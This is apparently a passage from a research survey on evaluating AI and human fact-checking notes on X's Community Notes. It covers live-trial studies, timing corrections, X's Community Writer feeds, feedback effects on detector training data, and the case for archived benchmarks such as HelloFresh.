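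Their first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts changes that would have happened anyway. If retweets of misleading posts fell by 20% after a launch, but retweets of comparable posts without notes fell by 15%, the estimated effect of the launch would be 5 percentage points. Their second method compared misleading tweets whose notes Twitter displayed with misleading tweets whose notes it did not display. They found no significant reduction in retweets or likes with either method. Laprevotte describes the reductions as "limited", which is slightly more favourable than the study's conclusion.

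After the worldwide launch, engagement fell for fact-checked tweets, whether misleading or not. This drop disappeared when the team looked only at authors whose tweets had received notes both before and after the launch. Contributors had begun to check different accounts, which could have looked like an effect of the notes in a simple before-and-after comparison.

The result is compatible with the Birdwatch experiment. Notes may strongly affect the people who see them but barely change total engagement, because most proposed notes never appear and the rest usually appear late. The estimate from this design also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the time, such as Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter between the two launches.

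### Open competition on X

In an open competition, several writers or detectors work on the same platform under the same rules. X has allowed this since September 2025, when it admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. Human contributors rate AI notes the same way they rate other notes, and X shows only those that pass its usual test.

To gain admission, a new AI writer first submits 50 notes that contributors don't see. X automatically checks that the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that raters would probably find enough of them helpful. The writer's later results determine how many notes it may submit. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun this process, 32 had published notes and 19 were still active.

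In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

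| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Average share of "helpful" ratings, right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Median number of ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes that X classified as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |

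All three groups of raters preferred the AI notes on average, yet X displayed the human notes more often. The main reason appears to be timing. Humans can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes have less time to collect ratings, which lowers their scores under X's formula. To reach the display threshold of 0.40, a note with 22 ratings needs an average of 0.56 after the adjustments for raters' generosity and viewpoint, compared with 0.47 for a note with 51 ratings.

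### Two corrections for timing

Li and Bakker's first correction analyses individual ratings instead of each note's final score, so a note no longer loses points for having few ratings. They coded ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Their model allows for differences between notes, between raters, and between raters' political viewpoints. If f is a rater's position on X's viewpoint scale, negative on the left and positive on the right, the estimated advantage of an AI note is

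0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f²

For a rater in the centre, the AI notes' advantage is 0.104, on top of an average of 0.785 for human notes. It is 0.100 for a rater at −0.5, 0.013 for one at +0.5, and zero at about +0.55. The advantage therefore comes mostly from raters in the centre and on the left, which matters on a platform that requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Adjusting for the time between a note's creation and each rating barely changed the estimate.

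The second correction keeps only ratings from people who rated every note on a post, so that the same people judge the AI and the human notes. This left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores with X's own program. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. X would have displayed 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes, a difference too small to be reliable. Both shares are low because this method discards most of the ratings.

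Neither correction removes the effect of reading order. Someone who reads a human note first may rate the AI note differently because they already know the facts, and X's data do not show which note each rater read first.

A third check supports the timing explanation more directly. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The two kinds received about the same number of ratings, and X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. The original gap largely disappears, though with about 200 notes of each kind, the margin of error is around 8 points.

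The evidence that AI notes are better than human notes is weaker. When Li and Bakker compared the platform's scores for every pair of AI and human notes on the same post, the AI note scored higher 52.3% of the time, but this fell to 46.4% when they gave each post equal weight. The comparison also leaves out posts on which the AI abstained, about 36% of those it received. Raters who disliked an AI note were more likely to say that the post didn't need one (36.6% against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

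### Who gets the easier posts

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of all AI writers by the think tank R Street, found the opposite result for displayed notes. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. R Street did not match the posts, so the AI and human writers could have been writing about very different posts.

The two studies together suggest that the choice of posts matters a great deal. X displayed 8.9% of human notes overall, but 18.02% of the human notes on posts that Li and Bakker's AI had also chosen. Posts that many users have flagged, and that an AI then considers worth correcting, are probably easier for any writer to correct. AI writers can also only mark posts as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes say that a post is not misleading. X does not display such notes under the rules that Chuai and colleagues describe in their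 roll-out study, but excluding them would raise the overall human rate only to about 11%.

The choice of posts can also make a system look worse. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of notes that an AI drafted and revised using contributors' suggestions. These notes were less likely to reach the display threshold than notes written only by humans or only by AI. However, most were on posts that attracted no other notes and received too few ratings, so the lower rate does not show that collaboration produces worse notes.

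### X's own AI writer

The largest competitor is X's own Community Writer, which uses two versions of Grok, one of which X trained specifically on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports on its operation from 2 to 29 June 2026. X offers AI writers four feeds of candidate posts. A post enters the smallest feed only if several users explicitly request a note, but it can enter the largest after a single sign of doubt, such as someone asking Grok whether it is true.

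The table gives each feed's coverage, meaning the share it contains of all posts on which X displayed a human-written note. The last two columns describe the feed after a model removes posts that seem unlikely to earn a displayed note.

| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Coverage | Posts kept by the filter | Coverage after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% | 100% | 24.3% |
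| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% | 86.4% | 51.4% |
| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% | 54.4% | 64.9% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% | 17.1% | 55.8% |

The XXL feed adds little coverage to the XL feed, but its posts are much younger. If the half-life of a misleading post's views is 6.6 hours, as estimated earlier, about 72% of views are still to come after 185 minutes, compared with 35% after 604 minutes.

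The XXL feed has 57 times as many posts as the small one but only three times as many that deserve a note, so these posts are about 19 times rarer in it. The filter makes them about 4.5 times more common, but it also discards roughly a quarter of the posts that deserve a note. During the four weeks, the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts. The filter kept 116,649, the writer submitted notes on 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946.

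Coverage counts only posts on which humans wrote a successful note, so a false post that no human noticed doesn't lower it.

The filter uses a post's content, its author's history and its engagement. To avoid hindsight leakage, the Community Writer records these features each time a post appears in a feed. If a post has 40 reposts when it enters the feed and 9,000 a week later, the training data contain the count of 40 that the filter would have seen when deciding.

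If the Community Writer handles a post within 45 minutes of posting, it can make a second attempt 45 minutes later, when users may have added more information. It also considers revising its undisplayed notes after one hour and three hours. These extra attempts led to displayed notes on 136 posts, about 4% of the writer's total. A separate model checks ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

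The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes, 52% of the notes that X displayed and 55% of the views of displayed notes, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it had deleted.

Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X and sets the rules for the feeds, the quotas and the scores. They state that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and quotas as other AI writers, and they have published its code. Outsiders can also check the notes and ratings, but Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues (2024), in *HelloFresh*, a benchmark that uses Community Notes, point out that X has not published the algorithm that decides which notes to show to which users.

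Raters may find a note helpful even if it is false. X trained one of the writing models on past ratings and uses other models to reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. The Community Writer's success therefore partly reflects how well it has learned raters' preferences. It might never submit an accurate correction that one political side would reject. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes predate AI writers.

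It is also unclear how many AI notes went to posts that would otherwise have had none. Among posts with displayed notes, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that human contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some might have written a note if the AI had not been first. R Street found that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which suggests that AI notes displaced few human ones up to March 2026. Keeping AI writers away from a random share of posts would answer the question more reliably.

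### How a detector changes its own data

Once a platform acts on a detector's answers, the detector's later training data changes, because corrections reduce reposts. Suppose false posts average 1,000 reposts and true posts 400, so wide spread is a useful warning sign. If the platform corrects 70% of the false posts early and stops them at 300 reposts, the average for false posts falls to 510. A detector retrained on the new data would treat wide spread as a much weaker warning sign, although uncorrected false posts still average 1,000 reposts.

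Running a system live can also change the labels it learns from. The Community Writer's filter learns from whether a post received a displayed note from anyone, including the Community Writer itself. If the filter rejects a post, the post is less likely to get a note, which makes the rejection look correct. Miller and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring the filter's accuracy only on notes from other writers. But those writers also choose which posts to write about, and many of them are AI systems that read the same feeds. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described power over the notes as increasingly concentrated in a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

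Users also influence the data by asking for notes. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that only 6.3% of requested posts had received the five requests needed to alert experienced writers. Among the English posts above that threshold, political posts were less likely to get a note than others, and posts by Republicans were more likely to get one than posts by Democrats. A detector trained on the resulting data would learn these patterns along with the differences between true and false posts.

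*Sayer* (2021) describes a similar effect in a live test of programs that manage cloud services. One program retrained every day on data that its own decisions had shaped. It initially performed as well as a program designed to avoid this problem, but its performance became uneven. For misinformation detectors, the random fact-checks described earlier are one remedy.

People who spread falsehoods also adapt. They can reword a claim, move it into a picture or present it as a joke, and keep whichever version escapes correction. Because the Community Writer is open, researchers can check it, but its opponents can also study its prompts and filters. A live score therefore measures a detector's performance against the tactics of a particular period, and using the detector may change those tactics.

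### The case for archives

These complications make the advantages of archive tests matter more. Researchers can repeat the tests, changing one component at a time to see what difference it makes. They could not do this with Li and Bakker's trial, because the posts, the raters and X's rules have all changed since.

Testing every detector on the same items also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one detector scores 82% accuracy and another 80%. If each judges a different set of 2,000 live posts, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 2.4 points, so the detector with the higher score could be the less accurate one. If both judge the same 2,000 posts and exactly one of them is right on 120 posts, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points.

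Testing on archived posts also avoids exposure effects. No detector gets a post ten hours late or scores lower because few people saw its answer. Li and Bakker needed several statistical corrections for problems that an experiment with archived posts could prevent by showing both notes to the same people in random order.

Finally, archive tests don't harm users, whereas a bad detector in a live trial can put warnings on true posts and waste people's time. R Street counted 277,282 ratings that called an AI note unnecessary, and estimates that these ratings took volunteers about 6,900 hours. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* advises against live tests of models that show no promise offline. A detector that performs badly on archived posts, even with hindsight, is unlikely to do well on a live platform.

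Outside researchers may be unable to run live tests, which depend on the platform's cooperation. Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes in March 2025, and Indicator's *A first look at Meta's Community Notes* reported that three months later the company had published nothing comparable to X's database. Meta has since rolled out the feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes* page.

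### Fresh archives

*HelloFresh* was an early attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches. Models judge whether a Community Note is helpful or whether other editors will accept a Wikipedia edit. Franzmeyer and colleagues planned to publish new items every quarter without labels, and to release the labels with the next quarter's items. This would test all models on the same items, which would be too recent to be in their training data.

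The researchers tested the idea on about 3,000 notes from October 2023 to January 2024 and about 4,000 Wikipedia edits from early 2024, all made after the knowledge cutoffs of the five models they used. The models ranked in largely the same order from one period to the next. To imitate real use, the researchers chose the instructions that worked best for each model on the first two periods and applied them to the next two. The best precision was 75% on notes and 90% on edits, with recall above 20%. The models, including GPT-4, are now several generations old.

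The benchmark is still easier than the live task. It contains equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful notes, but X had classified only 7,688 of the 100,007 notes from January 2024 as helpful. If all the others counted as unhelpful and a model accepted them as often as it accepted the unhelpful notes in the test, a precision of 75% would fall to about 20%. The benchmark also leaves out deleted posts, which may include some where a correction worked best, and posts with pictures or videos, which account for more than half of proposed notes. The models' F1 was about 30% lower on notes with few ratings, perhaps because X's classifications of those notes are less reliable.

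Withholding the labels for a quarter does not keep them secret, because X publishes each note's status after about two days. A team could look up the answers before submitting its predictions, and a model with web access might find them by accident. Franzmeyer and colleagues excluded pages on X and Wikipedia from the search results in their tests, but they acknowledge that other websites may repeat the content of those pages. Collecting each model's answers on the day a note appears would avoid this problem.
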